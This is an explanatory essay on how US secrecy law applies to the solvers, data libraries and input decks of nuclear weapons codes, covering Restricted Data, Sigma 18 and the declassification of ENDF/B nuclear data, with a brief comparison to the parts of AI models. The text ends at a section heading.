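# What is classified in a nuclear weapons code: solvers, data libraries or input decks, and the same question for AI models

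## The parts of a weapons simulation and the law of nuclear secrecy

A nuclear weapons code is a computer program that calculates how a nuclear weapon behaves, from the detonation of its chemical explosive to the release of nuclear energy. In the United States, Department of Energy laboratories such as Los Alamos National Laboratory write and run these programs. Much of what goes into them also has other uses. Engineers solve the equations of fluid motion to design jet engines, and reactor designers need tables of how neutrons interact with uranium. People therefore often summarize the secrecy rules by saying that the algorithms are open, the nuclear data are public and the designs are secret.

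The accuracy of that summary depends on what the parts of a simulation are and what American law counts as a nuclear secret. A related question now arises for AI models, whose developers can publish or withhold the design, training data and learned weights separately.

### One run from start to finish

Take a harmless object: a steel ball, one centimetre in radius, heated to 90 °C and dropped into a large tank of water at 20 °C. An engineer wants to know how warm the ball still is after a minute. (The numbers here are invented, though realistic.)

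She begins with the input deck, the file that specifies which object to simulate. The name comes from decks of punched cards. Her deck has a few lines that give a sphere, its radius, the word "steel", the two starting temperatures, a time step of one second and an instruction to stop after sixty steps. It doesn't describe how heat moves.

That is the job of the solver, the part of the program that computes how a physical system changes. This one treats the whole ball as having a single temperature and applies Newton's law of cooling, by which the ball loses heat in proportion to the gap between its own temperature T and the water's temperature Tw:

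dT/dt = −k (T − Tw), where k = hA / (mc)

Here A is the ball's surface area, m is its mass, c is the specific heat of steel (the energy needed to warm one kilogram by one degree) and h is a coefficient for how easily heat passes from the metal into the water. A computer cannot follow time continuously, so the solver advances in small steps. At each step, it subtracts k × (T − Tw) × (length of the step) from the old temperature.

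The program needs a value for k before the first step, and the quantities that determine k come from different places. The radius in the input deck gives the area and the volume. The density and specific heat of steel come from the data library, the tables of physical properties that the solver reads. The coefficient h is harder to derive from first principles, so the engineer may adjust it until the program reproduces a measured cooling curve. In that case h is a fitted constant, and it may well be stored in the code itself.

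Suppose k is 0.04 per second. The gap starts at 70 degrees, so the first step reduces it by 2.8 degrees and the second by about 2.7. After sixty steps the program writes 26.0 °C as the last line of its output file. The exact solution is 26.4 °C, and half-second steps would have given 26.2 °C. Much of the skill in writing solvers lies in keeping such errors small without making the run too slow.

The output file lists only times and temperatures, but anyone who knows the solver can read the cooling constant k off the curve. For a sphere, k equals 3h / (ρcr), where h is the heat transfer coefficient, ρ the density, c the specific heat and r the radius. Any engineering handbook gives ρ and c for steel, so a reader who also knows h can calculate the ball's radius even though the file contains no dimensions.

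A weapons simulation has the same parts, with many more solvers and far larger tables. A design code is a complete program that joins several solvers to simulate a nuclear weapon. The 1999 indictment in *United States of America vs. Wen Ho Lee*, the prosecution of a Los Alamos scientist over weapons files, includes a glossary that makes the same division into source code, input decks and data files. The data files include equations of state, which give a material's pressure and energy at each density and temperature. They also include neutron cross sections, which give the likelihood that a neutron will interact with a material, and opacities, which measure how strongly a material absorbs radiation.

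### Restricted Data

The first Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on August 1, 1946, created a category of secret called Restricted Data, according to *RD/FRD Indicators* (2026), a Department of Energy booklet for document reviewers. A second Act replaced the first in 1954 and is still in force. It defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" any of three subjects: designing, making or using atomic weapons; producing special nuclear material (plutonium, and uranium enriched in certain isotopes); and using that material to generate energy. The only exception is data that the government has declassified or moved out of the category.

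In *Declassifying Classified Information*, a chapter of a manual on security classification, Quist calls the two Acts the only American statutes ever to classify information. He also points out that neither Act states that Restricted Data are classified. The data are secret because of the controls that the Acts impose.

Most other government secrets are National Security Information, which rests on a presidential executive order. Such information becomes classified only when an official decides that disclosing it would damage national security. Restricted Data need no such decision, because data that meet the definition are "born classified", or secret from the moment somebody produces them. The Department of Energy's *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997), by a panel under Albert Narath, criticised this arrangement for encouraging officials to classify too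 much. The panel wanted the statute to cover only data "designated by the Secretary of Energy". The department's 2026 booklet still gives the definition as "all data concerning" the listed subjects.

In practice the doctrine is somewhat less strict than the phrase suggests. Under *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), Part 1045 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, new information that fits the definition is presumed to be Restricted Data until the director of the department's Office of Classification makes an "initial determination". The director considers, among other things, whether knowledgeable people already know the information, whether it would help an adversary or a terrorist build a weapon, and whether the public would benefit from its publication. If significant doubt about the need for secrecy remains, the director must not classify the information. The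 rules also presume that mathematics and theoretical physics are generally unclassified and that detailed designs of nuclear explosives are generally Restricted Data, but the director can depart from either presumption in a particular case.

The Department of Energy may classify information that a person generated without any government contract, but only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can do so, and only in writing. This requirement fits poorly with the idea of information that is secret from birth, because a named official has to decide to classify it.

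Part 1045 could eventually lapse. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) would have made it expire in July 2031 unless extended. The department withdrew that measure in July 2026, but an identical proposal is still pending, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026).

### Levels, guides and the people who apply them

The rules classify Restricted Data at three levels, according to the harm that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. Top Secret, the highest level, requires exceptionally grave damage. Secret requires "serious damage to the national security", and Confidential, the lowest, requires "undue risk to the common defense and security".

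The level is separate from the category. Sinkula (2018), in *A Handbook for Derivative Classifiers at Los Alamos National Laboratory*, gives the example of a document that contains some Secret National Security Information and some Confidential Restricted Data. The document takes the highest level and the highest category in it, so its cover reads Secret Restricted Data even though no single item inside has that classification. This matters for computer files because programmers often bundle many of them into one archive, and the archive's marking may be a poor guide to the classification of any particular file.

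The director makes initial determinations relatively rarely. The daily work is derivative classification, which means deciding whether a document reveals information that an approved guide already lists as classified. A classification guide lists classified items by topic and gives the level and category of each. In 1997 the Department of Energy had more than 50 guides at headquarters and about 800 local ones. At Los Alamos the people who apply them are almost always senior staff with expertise in a physical science or engineering. They hold a high-level clearance, pass a test on classification principles and take another every two years.

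These reviewers have little discretion when a guide does not cover a topic. Sinkula warns that the omission does not make the information unclassified, and a reviewer may not invent a classification for it either. The question goes to the Office of Classification, which has 30 days to establish whether existing guidance applies and 90 days to report the outcome if it has to make a new determination. Until then, everyone must protect the material as at least Secret Restricted Data.

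The main difficulty for an outsider is that the guides are not public. The Code of Federal Regulations requires agencies to limit even the unclassified guides to people with a need to know. Outsiders therefore cannot look up whether a type of solver is classified. They have to work it out from the published rules, court papers and what the department has chosen to release.

### Information and the files that carry it

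Part 1045 distinguishes information from the medium that holds it, and this distinction determines how the rules apply to software. "Information" means facts, data or knowledge. The medium is "matter", and classified matter is anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information. The Department of Energy used to refer to documents, but it explains in the preamble to the current rule, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), that it removed that word and now refers to matter throughout.

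Sinkula's Los Alamos handbook keeps the older word "document" but defines it broadly, as any record of information regardless of its physical form. Its examples include data processing "input, memory, program or output", so input decks, solvers, tables of cross sections and files of results are all documents. Any of them can be classified, but not merely because of the kind of file it is.

So "are solvers classified?" has no general answer. A reviewer has to ask whether this solver reveals something that a guide lists. The engineer's cooling program, with nothing in it but Newton's law, reveals what any textbook does. Suppose, though, that the measured cooling curve came from a ball whose make-up was secret, and that she tuned h to match it. The equations on the screen would look the same, but one number in the program would now carry a trace of the secret ball. Whether that trace is enough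 to reveal anything is a matter of judgment, and Sinkula accordingly tells reviewers to consider how an item is used and what inferences a reader could draw from it and its context. (Further rules, on association and compilation, cover unclassified facts that become classified when someone joins or collects them.)

### What secrecy can and cannot protect

A rule against disclosing information cannot always keep it from an adversary, who may find it out anyway. The 1997 review group therefore sorted information by its "protectability", meaning the ability to shield it from potential adversaries.

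Subjective information reflects human decisions and intentions, such as a military plan or the date of a shipment. An adversary cannot work it out independently by studying nature, so he has to steal it or be told. The Department of Energy group concluded that such information is "unconditionally protectable" with strict control, although some of it loses its value as soon as the event takes place.

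Scientific information, which the group also called objective, is knowledge of the physical world. A scientific question has only one right answer, which any skilled investigator can discover, so secrecy can at best delay others. The length of the delay depends on the money and effort that discovery takes, and officials need to keep track of outside researchers' progress. The group saw little point in protecting what has already appeared in journals. It made an important allowance for facts learned in exotic ways, such as nuclear explosive testing. Those facts may stay protected for a long time, even though another country could in theory discover them for itself.

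Technical information lies between these and concerns a method, process or device for achieving some result. It has to obey the laws of nature, but several methods may achieve the same result. The group judged that technical information is often easier to protect than scientific information, but warned against confident estimates of how long a secret would last. A methodical investigator might miss a particular technique for years however much he spends, while a clever one might reach the same goal cheaply by another route.

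In the steel ball example, the specific heat of steel is objective, because every competent laboratory will measure the same value. The radius is subjective, because the engineer chose one centimetre and nobody could discover her choice by studying steel in general. Her method of stepping through time is technical, because it is one of many that would work. On this view, the common summary that algorithms are open, data are public and designs are secret makes some sense, because secrecy then falls mostly where it works best.

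The distinction is less clear for weapons. A property of matter may be objective but still out of reach, if it can be measured only in the conditions of a nuclear explosion. And a weapon design is not an arbitrary choice like the radius of the ball. Physics limits what will work, so another country's designers can arrive at a similar design without a leak. The review group thought that classification "may delay, but cannot prevent" the acquisition of a first-generation weapon, and that it has a larger effect on the cost and time of developing more advanced ones.

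### The parts of an AI model

A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI models, also has separable parts. Suppose the engineer trains a small one to predict the ball's temperature from its radius and the time elapsed. The architecture consists of the network's layers, their connections and the operations they perform. Hers might have two inputs that feed ten units, which feed a single output. The training data are the examples from which the network learns, here perhaps thousands of cooling curves that she computed with the solver. The weights are the numbers that scale and shift the signals as they pass from layer to layer, and this network has 41 of them. They start as random values, and training adjusts them gradually until the network's predictions come close to the examples. One sentence can describe the architecture without mentioning steel or water, and the same architecture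 could learn to predict house prices. What this network has learned about cooling balls is in the 41 weights, although nobody wrote them by hand and none of them has a label such as "specific heat". Large language models have the same parts, with billions of weights or more.

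## Solvers: when a physics code is open and when it is classified

The claim that the algorithms are open is hard to test because people use "algorithm" for several things that the rules treat differently. It can mean an equation, a method for solving it on a computer, a general-purpose program built on that method, or a complete weapons design code.

### From an equation to a design code

A puff of dye drifting down a water pipe is enough to show the differences. If the water moves at a steady speed u, the concentration of dye, c, obeys

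∂c/∂t + u ∂c/∂x = 0

where t is time and x is distance along the pipe. In words, the dye travels at speed u and keeps its shape. This is an equation, and any textbook on fluids contains it.

A numerical method turns the equation into arithmetic. One of the simplest, the upwind method, divides the pipe into short cells and works out each cell's new concentration from its own old value and that of its upstream neighbour:

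new c(i) = c(i) − (uΔt/Δx) × [c(i) − c(i−1)]

Here i numbers the cells, Δx is the length of a cell and Δt is the time step. Suppose the water moves at one metre per second, the cells are one metre long and the step is half a second, so that uΔt/Δx is 0.5. All the dye starts in cell 2. After one step, half of it is in cell 2 and half in cell 3. After two steps, cells 2, 3 and 4 hold a quarter, a half and a quarter of it. Real dye would have moved exactly one metre in that second and would all be in cell 3. The upwind method gets the average position right but smears the dye out, and mathematicians have spent decades devising other ways to approximate the same solution with less smearing.

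A general-purpose code packages methods like the upwind method with the tools a user needs to apply them to her own problem, such as a way to describe the pipe and a choice of fluids. Someone who has never heard of the upwind method can then study a sewer or a fuel line. In a design code the solvers run together, so the motion of a material and the flow of heat through it affect each other at every step. Its developers have to decide which solvers to join and how the solvers exchange results, and no single equation determines those choices.

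The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the branch of the Department of Energy that oversees the weapons laboratories, makes a similar distinction. In its *Advanced Simulation and Computing National Code Strategy* (2009), "integrated codes" are the finished programs that weapon designers and analysts run. Their components range from particle transport modules to general numerical libraries, such as solvers for linear equations.

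### The department's paired list

In the 1990s the Department of Energy drew up a list for outside readers that sets unclassified topics beside related classified ones. The list appears to belong to the "Draft Public Guidelines to Department of Energy Classification of Information", a 57-page paper dated June 27, 1994, which the National Research Council's *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995) includes among its references. A draft summary for the public binds nobody, and reviewers at the laboratories work from the real guides. But the list covers codes in far more detail than the current federal regulation, which doesn't mention them. Its main entries on physics and computing are these:

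| Subject | Unclassified | Classified |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrodynamics (fluid motion) and radiation transport (the movement of radiation through matter) | Basic theory, when nobody is applying it to the design of nuclear explosives | Theory and experiments that reveal an interest in weapon design or are important to it |
| Instabilities at the boundary between two fluids | General analytical theory | Methods of calculating how materials mix in weapons, and the calculations themselves |
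| Transport codes | Theory, methods and codes in general | Codes "authoritatively identified" as used or useful for weapon design |
| Computing | Techniques not associated with weapon design | All descriptions, except the name, of codes developed or used for weapon design |
| Names and uses of codes | The names of codes used for weapon design | The fact that an unclassified code is used or useful for weapon design |
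| Codes from unclassified programs | Codes and results that reveal nothing classified | Codes or results that reveal classified material properties or design information |

Almost every entry in the right-hand column depends on a connection with weapons rather than on a branch of mathematics. The separate entry for plasma physics follows the same pattern. The field is unclassified "as such" and when applied to magnetic fusion, astrophysics and geophysics, but classified where an investigation reveals secret weapon design information.

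The department also defined "design information" broadly for this purpose, to include anything necessary for building a device and anything that contributes to understanding how a device functions. A solver contains no blueprint, so it would rarely meet the first test, but it could well meet the second.

### Equations and methods

An equation is the least likely of the four to be classified, because basic science is presumed unclassified under *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* in the Code of Federal Regulations (RD is Restricted Data, and the other two are related categories). Officials may depart from that presumption, but to classify the dye equation they would have to explain why a fact in every textbook needs protection.

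The 1994 list had a wider exception, which classified theoretical work on hydrodynamics or radiation transport if it was "important to nuclear weapon design", even if the author never mentioned a weapon. So the physics was never completely open. A theorist could in principle produce a classified result about fluids with pencil and paper and might have no way of knowing, because judging whether the result matters to weapon design takes knowledge of weapon design.

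Numerical methods are mostly open too, subject to the same sort of condition. A mathematician who finds a version of the upwind method that smears less can publish it. But if she works at a weapons laboratory and devised the method to fix a fault that appears only in weapons calculations, a paper explaining the fault might reveal what those calculations involve, even though the method itself would work equally well for dye.

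The department was stricter about mixing. When a shock wave crosses the boundary between two materials, small ripples in the boundary grow and the materials begin to mix, an effect known as the Richtmyer–Meshkov instability. The general theory is unclassified, but methods of calculating the mixing of materials inside weapons are classified. The 2009 NNSA strategy prints nine frames from a Los Alamos simulation of such an instability, in which a shock passes from copper into a gas, but it only mentions "instabilities and mix" among the physics that weapons codes may contain.

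### Why the use of a public code can be secret

The oddest entry in the 1994 list classifies the fact that weapon designers rely on a particular unclassified code. Suppose hydrologists wrote a program called Brook to model floods, and anyone can download it. If a weapon designer announced that her group relied on Brook, her statement would be classified, even though the program and its manual would remain public.

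The list gives no reason. A plausible reason is that an American endorsement would help a foreign team that wants to simulate a weapon. Such a team can choose among many public codes, but it probably has no nuclear tests to check them against. American designers do have such tests, so if they say that Brook works, the foreign team can skip trying the alternatives and have more confidence in Brook's answers. The designers' choice of Brook is also subjective information, the kind that secrecy protects best.

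The Department of Energy applies similar reasoning to foreign weapon programs. In a 2026 booklet for document reviewers, it warns that an American expert's analysis of another country's nuclear program can be Restricted Data because of what it reveals about American technology. The analysis need not be detailed: "A simple statement on the viability of the design would be enough." A statement on the viability of a code would reveal information in much the same way.

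Under a policy known as "No Comment", cleared laboratory staff therefore have to be careful how they respond when classified information appears in the open literature. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Handbook for DCs at LANL* (the Sinkula handbook; DCs are derivative classifiers) tells them to learn how to discuss classified subjects with people who have no clearance. An expert who corrects one error in a conversation about codes may confirm everything she leaves uncorrected.

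The rule on use is hard to reconcile with the rule on names. The names of codes used for weapon design are unclassified, so a laboratory may say that a named program is a weapon design code, but it may not say this about Brook. Perhaps the difference is that outsiders already have Brook and can run it, whereas they know only the name of a purpose-built weapons code. The draft doesn't explain how a reviewer should handle a code that exists in both a public and a restricted version.

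As worded, the entry on transport codes goes further. It makes the code itself classified, not just the fact of its use, once somebody has "authoritatively identified" it as useful for weapon design. Nobody could enforce that against a program already on thousands of computers. The practical effect is presumably to stop officials from making the identification.

The secret may be a weak one, because outsiders can often guess which codes a laboratory uses from its funding, job advertisements and staff publications. A guess is still less useful than a confirmation, since the foreign team in the example would have to test it. The rule also keeps the developers of an open code from learning that people rely on it for calculations where an error would be serious. That objection is harder to answer, unless designers find ways to report errors without saying how they came across them.

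### Who has to check a code before release

What a code is used for also affects the review it needs. Los Alamos normally requires a classification review of technical documents, but the Department of Energy has approved exemptions for subjects that it considers free of secrets. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Designated Unclassified Subject Areas (DUSAs)* (1995) lists the exemptions as of that year, which include the human genome, fossil energy, earth sciences and the design of particle accelerators. The accelerator exemption expressly includes "simulation tools and design codes", such as programs that calculate how a beam of particles moves through magnets.

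A physicist at Los Alamos who wrote such a program for a research accelerator could therefore certify for herself that it was exempt. The laboratory would still number the publication and check it for patents, but would not review it for classification. She could not certify the program herself if her work supported radiography for the nuclear weapons program, which uses particle beams to make X-ray images of experiments, even if the beam equations were identical. Leaving the application out of the paper would not help, because the guide removes the exemption from any information with a classified application, "whether or not stated".

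If her program loses the exemption, somebody else has to review it and may well decide it is unclassified. The exemptions also apply only at Los Alamos. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the other laboratory that designs nuclear explosives, had its own list, which Los Alamos staff could not rely on. Under the guide, there must be "absolutely no question" that an exemption applies, and a scientist who applies one wrongly and discloses something secret can face penalties.

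The 2018 Los Alamos National Laboratory handbook covers software in general only very briefly. Its "Computer Codes" passage states that codes are subject to special Department of Energy requirements before public release and that each receives an LA-CC number, then refers the reader to the laboratory's intellectual property office. It gives no test for telling an open solver from a classified one. One of the handbook's general rules partly fills this gap by requiring that a document from a classified subject area meant for the public go to the laboratory's Classification Office, because a local reviewer's approval isn't sufficient.

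### Weapon design codes and Sigma 18

Integrated design codes are the clearest case of classified codes. The 1994 list classifies everything about such a code except its name, but it does allow the general statement that some weapon design codes use multidimensional hydrodynamics, radiation transport and thermonuclear fusion, as long as nobody specifies which codes.

By 2009 the permitted statement was slightly longer. NNSA wrote that all it could disclose in an unclassified setting was that the physics in nuclear weapons codes "may include" hydrodynamics, radiation transport, fission, thermonuclear burn, the burning of high explosives, and instabilities and mix. It could say far more about the code that assesses the non-nuclear behaviour of weapons, although that code also serves the weapons program. For that code, the same document lists fracture, turbulent combustion, the melting and solidifying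 of materials, fluid flow at low and high speed, and combinations of these.

The current regulation supports the secrecy of design codes only by implication. The Code of Federal Regulations presumes that detailed weapon designs are secret, along with "functional descriptions" of nuclear explosives. A program that calculates how such a device functions closely resembles a functional description.

A more explicit text is an order on access. Within Restricted Data, the department marks off certain weapon information in "Sigma" categories, which add a further limit on who may see it. The Department of Energy's *Control of Nuclear Weapon Data* (2011) abolished ten old categories and created a new one, Sigma 18. The old categories covered subjects such as the theory of operation of weapons, their manufacture and the size of the stockpile, and none of their descriptions mentions computer codes.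 Sigma 18 does. It consists of three kinds of complete weapon design and two kinds of code:

- weapon design codes with one-dimensional hydrodynamics and radiation transport, together with fission or thermonuclear burn or both;
- weapon design codes with two-dimensional and three-dimensional capabilities.

The number of dimensions describes how much of an object's shape a code can represent. A one-dimensional model of the heated steel ball would follow the temperature from the centre to the surface, assuming it was the same in every direction. A three-dimensional model could include a dent on one side. Under the order, a one-dimensional weapon design code counts as Sigma 18 only if it contains particular physics, but this condition doesn't apply to codes with more dimensions. A simple one-dimensional code without nuclear burn would apparently fall outside the category, though it could still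 be Restricted Data.

The words "weapon design" are decisive in both entries. The order does not cover the three-dimensional fluid codes that aircraft engineers use. However, it does not define a weapon design code or mention solvers taken out of one. If a programmer copied the linear equation solver from a Sigma 18 code into a separate file, a reviewer would have to judge that file by what it revealed.

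The definition of Sigma 18 helps explain why the category includes codes as well as blueprints. It covers information that would let another country build or improve a nuclear weapon, based on a proven American one, "without nuclear testing or with minimal research and development". A design code fits that description because the United States uses codes in place of tests. NNSA explained that simulation is the only recourse once age or deliberate modification has changed a weapon's nuclear components from the configuration that designers tested underground. Codes are good enough for that work partly because developers have adjusted some of the numbers in them to match old test results, so anyone who stole a code would also benefit from those tests.

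In practice the extra limit mainly affects people outside the weapons complex. The Department of Energy presumes that employees of the weapons laboratories and plants with a Q clearance, its highest, may see Sigma 18 material if they need it for their work. It describes the category as "not a managed program" inside the complex. People outside, including military officers with Top Secret clearances, need formal approval, which lasts at most a year. Secret Restricted Data on weapons may ordinarily be sent over SIPRNET, the Defense Department's secret computer network, but Sigma 18 data may not.

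Sigma categories contain only Secret and Top Secret information, so every Sigma 18 code is at least Secret Restricted Data. A file may still lack the Sigma 18 label, because the department does not require one inside a site's classified network until somebody prints the material or sends it elsewhere.

Sigma 18 still exists, according to the department's 2026 booklet, and official descriptions of it still listed both kinds of code in 2020.

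### What the laboratories publish

The laboratories nevertheless release a lot of solver software. Lawrence Livermore distributes MFEM, an open-source library of finite element methods. These methods divide an object into small pieces and approximate the solution on each piece with a simple function. The library is general enough for problems in electromagnetism, structural mechanics and fluid flow.

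Livermore also publishes Laghos, a much smaller program that uses MFEM to solve the Euler equations, the standard equations for a compressible gas without friction. Its grid moves with the gas, as in many codes that simulate shock waves. Anyone can read the source code and run it on textbook problems. Laghos assumes a simple gas law, whereas a larger code would read tables of material data, and it doesn't model radiation or nuclear reactions.

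Small programs like Laghos reproduce the pattern of calculation in a large code, so that computer manufacturers and university researchers can test new machines and programming techniques without access to the large code. NNSA planned a suite of such "compact applications" in its 2009 strategy, when it feared that new kinds of processor would force its laboratories to rebuild their weapons codes. It also wanted more collaboration with universities on algorithms that would run efficiently on very large computers. If the laboratories had treated every numerical method as secret, they would have had to solve those problems alone.

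Laboratories tend to publish descriptions of their larger codes rather than the software itself. Livermore researchers have published papers on MARBL, which builds on MFEM and couples fluid motion with other physics. They present it as a tool for studying matter at extreme temperatures and pressures, as in laser fusion experiments. The laboratory has not posted the source code. In 2008 Los Alamos researchers and colleagues published a journal article on RAGE, a code for fluid motion and radiation that was later developed into xRAGE. The article describes the code's data structures and its methods for fluid motion and radiation, and reports tests of its accuracy.

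Detailed articles about codes of this kind are hard to reconcile with the 1994 entry that classified "all descriptions (except the name)" of codes developed or used for weapon design. The department may have relaxed the rule after the draft, or its reviewers may separate a code's general physics, which they can release, from the versions, settings and data that would connect it with weapons. The second explanation fits better with the rest of the list, which permits codes from unclassified programs as long as they reveal nothing secret, but the public rules don't confirm either one.

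An outsider also cannot conclude that a code is classified because a laboratory has withheld it. The 1995 Los Alamos National Laboratory guide excludes several kinds of information from its review exemption for reasons unrelated to classification. These include company secrets, work for outside sponsors who have kept control over publication, and export-controlled technical data. A solver may therefore be unpublished because it contains a partner's proprietary mesh generator rather than weapons physics.

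## Data libraries: public nuclear data, and equations of state that are partly secret

Almost all the nuclear data a solver reads, such as neutron cross sections, are now public. American officials released them piece by piece between 1946 and 1961. Equations of state and opacities are only partly public, and those for heavy elements can still be secret.

### What ENDF/B contains

Anyone can download ENDF/B, the main American library of evaluated nuclear data, which are recommended values for nuclear reactions. The current release, ENDF/B-VIII.1, came out on August 30, 2024, according to *ENDF Library Update*, a talk to the library's contributors (Nobre, 2024). Nobre manages the library at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York.

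The library has 15 parts. The part on neutron reactions covers 558 materials, and the part on radioactive decay covers 3,821 (Nobre, Capote and colleagues, 2025, *ENDF/B-VIII.1*). Another part describes how slow neutrons scatter in substances such as water and graphite, and release VIII.1 expanded it from 33 materials to 114. The library includes the main isotopes of uranium and plutonium, as well as those of silicon and lead.

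To see what a solver does with a cross section, take a slab of an invented material. Let N be the number of nuclei in a cubic centimetre and σ the cross section, which is the effective target area of one nucleus. The fraction of neutrons that cross x centimetres of the slab without hitting anything is

e^(−Nσx)

If Nσ is 0.1 per centimetre, 37% of the neutrons travel ten centimetres without colliding. The formula is the same for every material, but σ changes with the material, the reaction and the energy of the neutron, often sharply, so a library needs long tables rather than single values.

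ENDF/B gives every material a number and divides its data into numbered files. File 3 has cross sections, file 4 has the angles at which particles leave a reaction, and file 5 has their energies. Each file has a section for each type of reaction. This arrangement dates from the early 1960s, when some transport programs had built-in cross sections that users could not change. According to Holden, in *Historic Perspective*, reactor designers sometimes could not use measurements that had been available for more than five years. Laboratories with separate libraries got different answers for the same reactor, and because every library had its own format, they could not easily find out why.

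The division between solver and data library began as a convenience for reactor designers and had nothing to do with secrecy, but it later made publishing one without the other much easier.

The Cross Section Evaluation Working Group (CSEWG), a collaboration of laboratories, companies and universities, produces the library, and the National Nuclear Data Center at Brookhaven distributes it. The group met at Brookhaven as early as June 1966, according to Holden's *A Short History of Nuclear Data and Its Evaluation* (2001), although Nobre and colleagues date its formation to 1968, the year of its first release.

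The American weapons laboratories contribute to ENDF/B and use it. By 1975, a Los Alamos neutron code could take its cross sections from ENDF, from Livermore or from the British weapons laboratory at Aldermaston (*Neutronics Calculation Advances at Los Alamos*, 2021). In August 2025, *Release of Lib81* (Gibson, Saller and colleagues, 2025) announced a version of ENDF/B-VIII.1 in the format that Los Alamos transport codes read. The public library is evidently good enough for much of the laboratory's work, though this doesn't rule out unpublished data for some purposes.

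### How evaluators arrive at a number

Experiments on the same reaction often disagree, and nobody has measured it at some neutron energies. An evaluator collects the measurements, fills the gaps with calculations from nuclear models and recommends a value with an uncertainty. Nobre and colleagues describe most of the evaluations in the current release as "hand crafted" by experts, with limited help from machine learning in some cases.

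The evaluator then uploads the file to a shared repository, where automated tests check its format and look for errors. Other specialists review it, and once they approve it, another group tests the library against benchmark experiments. Many of these are critical assemblies, arrangements of nuclear material in which a chain reaction just sustains itself. If a calculation predicts that the reaction would grow or die out, the data or the model of the experiment is wrong.

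The new evaluation of plutonium-239, a joint effort by Los Alamos, Livermore, Oak Ridge National Laboratory and an international network, shows how much judgment this can take. Calculations for power reactors with heavily used fuel were more accurate if each fission by a slow neutron released slightly more neutrons on average, but calculations for many experiments with plutonium solutions were more accurate if it released slightly fewer. The evaluators chose a compromise. For faster neutrons, they raised the average by up to 0.1% over part of the energy range so that calculations would match Jezebel, a much-studied critical assembly of plutonium metal. That change was well within the uncertainty of about 0.5%.

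A cross section is scientific information under the 1997 review group's scheme, but the number in the library also reflects some human judgment. It depends on the true physical value, and also on which experiments the evaluators trusted and which benchmarks they chose to match.

The repository itself is closed to the public, which Nobre and colleagues attribute to the nature of the sponsors who fund much of the work. Members of CSEWG can request access. Outsiders get the finished tables and logs of the main changes, but not the reviewers' discussions. Nobre also reported that the national laboratories did an export-control review of the long paper describing the release before the group submitted it to a journal.

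### The releases of 1946 to 1961

Physicists began to hide nuclear data before any law required it. They published more than a hundred papers on fission within about a year of its discovery, but by 1941 many scientists in the United States, Canada and Britain had agreed to stop publishing them. Holden writes that Japanese scientists noticed the silence, as did the Soviet physicist Georgi Flerov, who wrote to Stalin urging him to set up a uranium committee.

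During the wartime bomb project at Los Alamos, Hans Bethe started the practice of periodically writing down the best available cross sections. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021) traces the modern public national libraries back to the resulting *Los Alamos Handbook of Nuclear Physics*.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions 1946 to the Present* (2001), known as RDD-7, lists each postwar release with the year of the decision and the exceptions that officials kept at the time. It is a historical record, and the department lets reviewers rely on it only as a last resort.

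In 1946 officials released all nuclear properties of "non-classified substances". This made data on ordinary materials public, but most of the interesting information about uranium and plutonium stayed classified.

The guide of March 1948, which followed a conference with Britain and Canada, reversed the rule. It released the nuclear properties of all isotopes, with listed exceptions. For thorium and heavier elements, the exceptions covered spontaneous fission, the number of neutrons released per fission, and all neutron reactions below 25 million electronvolts (MeV). Neutrons in a reactor carry far less energy than that, so the exceptions covered nearly everything a reactor designer would want to know. A physicist could publish the mass and spin of a plutonium nucleus, but not how readily a slow neutron would split it.

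Under one of the stranger 1948 exceptions, scientists could disclose that uranium-236 comes from the decay of plutonium-240, but not that any other reaction produces it. The guide also set a maximum sample size for most heavy isotopes, ranging from tracer quantities to grams. A fact stayed secret if researchers could have learned it only from a larger sample, presumably because it would have shown how much of the material the government had.

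Two years later fewer exceptions remained, mainly for six isotopes: uranium-233, 235, 236 and 238, and plutonium-239 and 240. Even for these, the 1950 decisions released some properties, such as the energies of fission fragments. They also released the likelihood that slow neutrons would split uranium-235, with no limit on accuracy. An appendix gave the uranium data that mattered for a short list of research reactors.

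Officials still protected data on xenon-135 and carbon, though neither is a bomb material. Xenon-135 is a fission product that absorbs neutrons in a running reactor, and carbon, in the form of very pure graphite, slows neutrons down in some reactors. The government used reactors to make plutonium, so these data could have helped another country do the same.

The changes of the mid-1950s favoured civilian reactors. In August 1955 the United Nations held a conference in Geneva on peaceful uses of atomic energy. Brookhaven issued *Heavy element cross sections presented at Geneva, August 1955* for it, as a supplement to its main data compilation, Hughes and Harvey (1955). Officials had already released part of the American data by 1950, so a retrospective from the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, oversimplifies when it describes the data of the 1950s as classified. It describes the Geneva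 meetings of 1955 and 1958 as the first attempts at exchange between the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. Important gaps did remain in the American data. When officials opened up an Army power reactor project in 1955, they still withheld the cross section of uranium-235 for neutrons above 0.1 MeV.

In 1956 officials released all nuclear data on reactor technology except what might matter to weapons. The broadest decision came in 1959. It declassified all nuclear data with two exceptions:

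- some cross sections of lithium for neutrons between 1 and 25 MeV;
- data from weapon tests that would reveal significant information about the detonations.

Officials lifted the lithium exception in 1961, but the physics chapter of the Department of Energy's list records no decision lifting the exception for weapon tests.

### The restricted edition of 1979

Declassified nuclear data were not always freely distributed. When ENDF/B-V appeared in June 1979, the Department of Energy restricted its distribution, which had not happened with any earlier version, according to the National Nuclear Data Center's *ENDF/B-V Evaluated Nuclear Data Library*. Users outside the United States and Canada's Chalk River laboratory had to request restricted evaluations individually and wait for a decision on each.

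A timeline Nobre showed in 2024 labels this edition "classified", but that is probably loose wording. The other accounts of the library mention only a limit on distribution, which does not turn data into Restricted Data.

Brookhaven National Laboratory released the next version, ENDF/B-VI, in the first half of 1990 with no restrictions on distribution or use, according to its *ENDF-201*. The limits on ENDF/B-V remained for a while, even though the newer, better data were now public. In April 1991, White reminded colleagues at Oak Ridge that those limits still applied, in *Availability of the Official Release of ENDF/B VI* (1991).

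### Limits by element and pressure

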